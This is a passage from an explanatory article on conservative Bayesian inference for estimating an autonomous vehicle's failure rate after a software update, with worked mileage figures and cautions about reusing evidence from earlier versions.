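After each update, an operator can neither discard all its earlier miles nor simply add them to the new version's. Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a belief they can justify, such as 90% confidence that the failure rate meets an engineering goal, instead of a complete prior. The method then assumes the least favourable prior consistent with that belief.

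When the software has driven n miles without an incident, the calculation is short. Let g be the goal and L the higher limit that the assessor wants to rule out. In the worst case, the true rate is either exactly g or just above L, which gives

odds that the rate is below L = starting odds × e^((L − g)n)

Suppose the goal is one incident per 10 million miles and the limit is one per million. With 90% confidence that the software meets the goal, the starting odds are 9 to 1, and about 830,000 miles without an incident raise them to 19 to 1, or 95%. Starting from 50% confidence, reaching 95% takes 3.3 million miles, slightly more than the rule of three requires with no prior knowledge.

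An old version's record can help justify that starting confidence, but only if the assessor has reason to think the new version is similar. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to two failure rates, one before and one after a change, and let the assessor state a partial belief about how they are related. As a simple illustration, suppose the assessor is 95% sure that the old version's rate is below the limit and 90% sure that the new version's rate is no higher. The chance that either belief is wrong is at most 15%, so the assessor can start with at least 85% confidence that the new version's rate is below the limit.

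The assessor has to make the 90% judgement after seeing the old version's record. The better the old version turns out to be, the harder it is for the new one to match, so a figure chosen beforehand may be too optimistic. Zhao and colleagues also warn against basing safety decisions on a falling trend in disengagements, since earlier improvements do not guarantee that the next version will be better.

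A new software architecture, a thoroughly retrained model or a move to another country may noticeably alter the failure rate. A separate safety system that does not use machine learning may keep the overall rate steadier, but an update still changes which errors that system has to catch.

An operator takes a risk by keeping earlier evidence for every behaviour that an update was not meant to affect. For example, the new prediction method in the August 2025 release would have given an operator no reason to discard the evidence on school buses.
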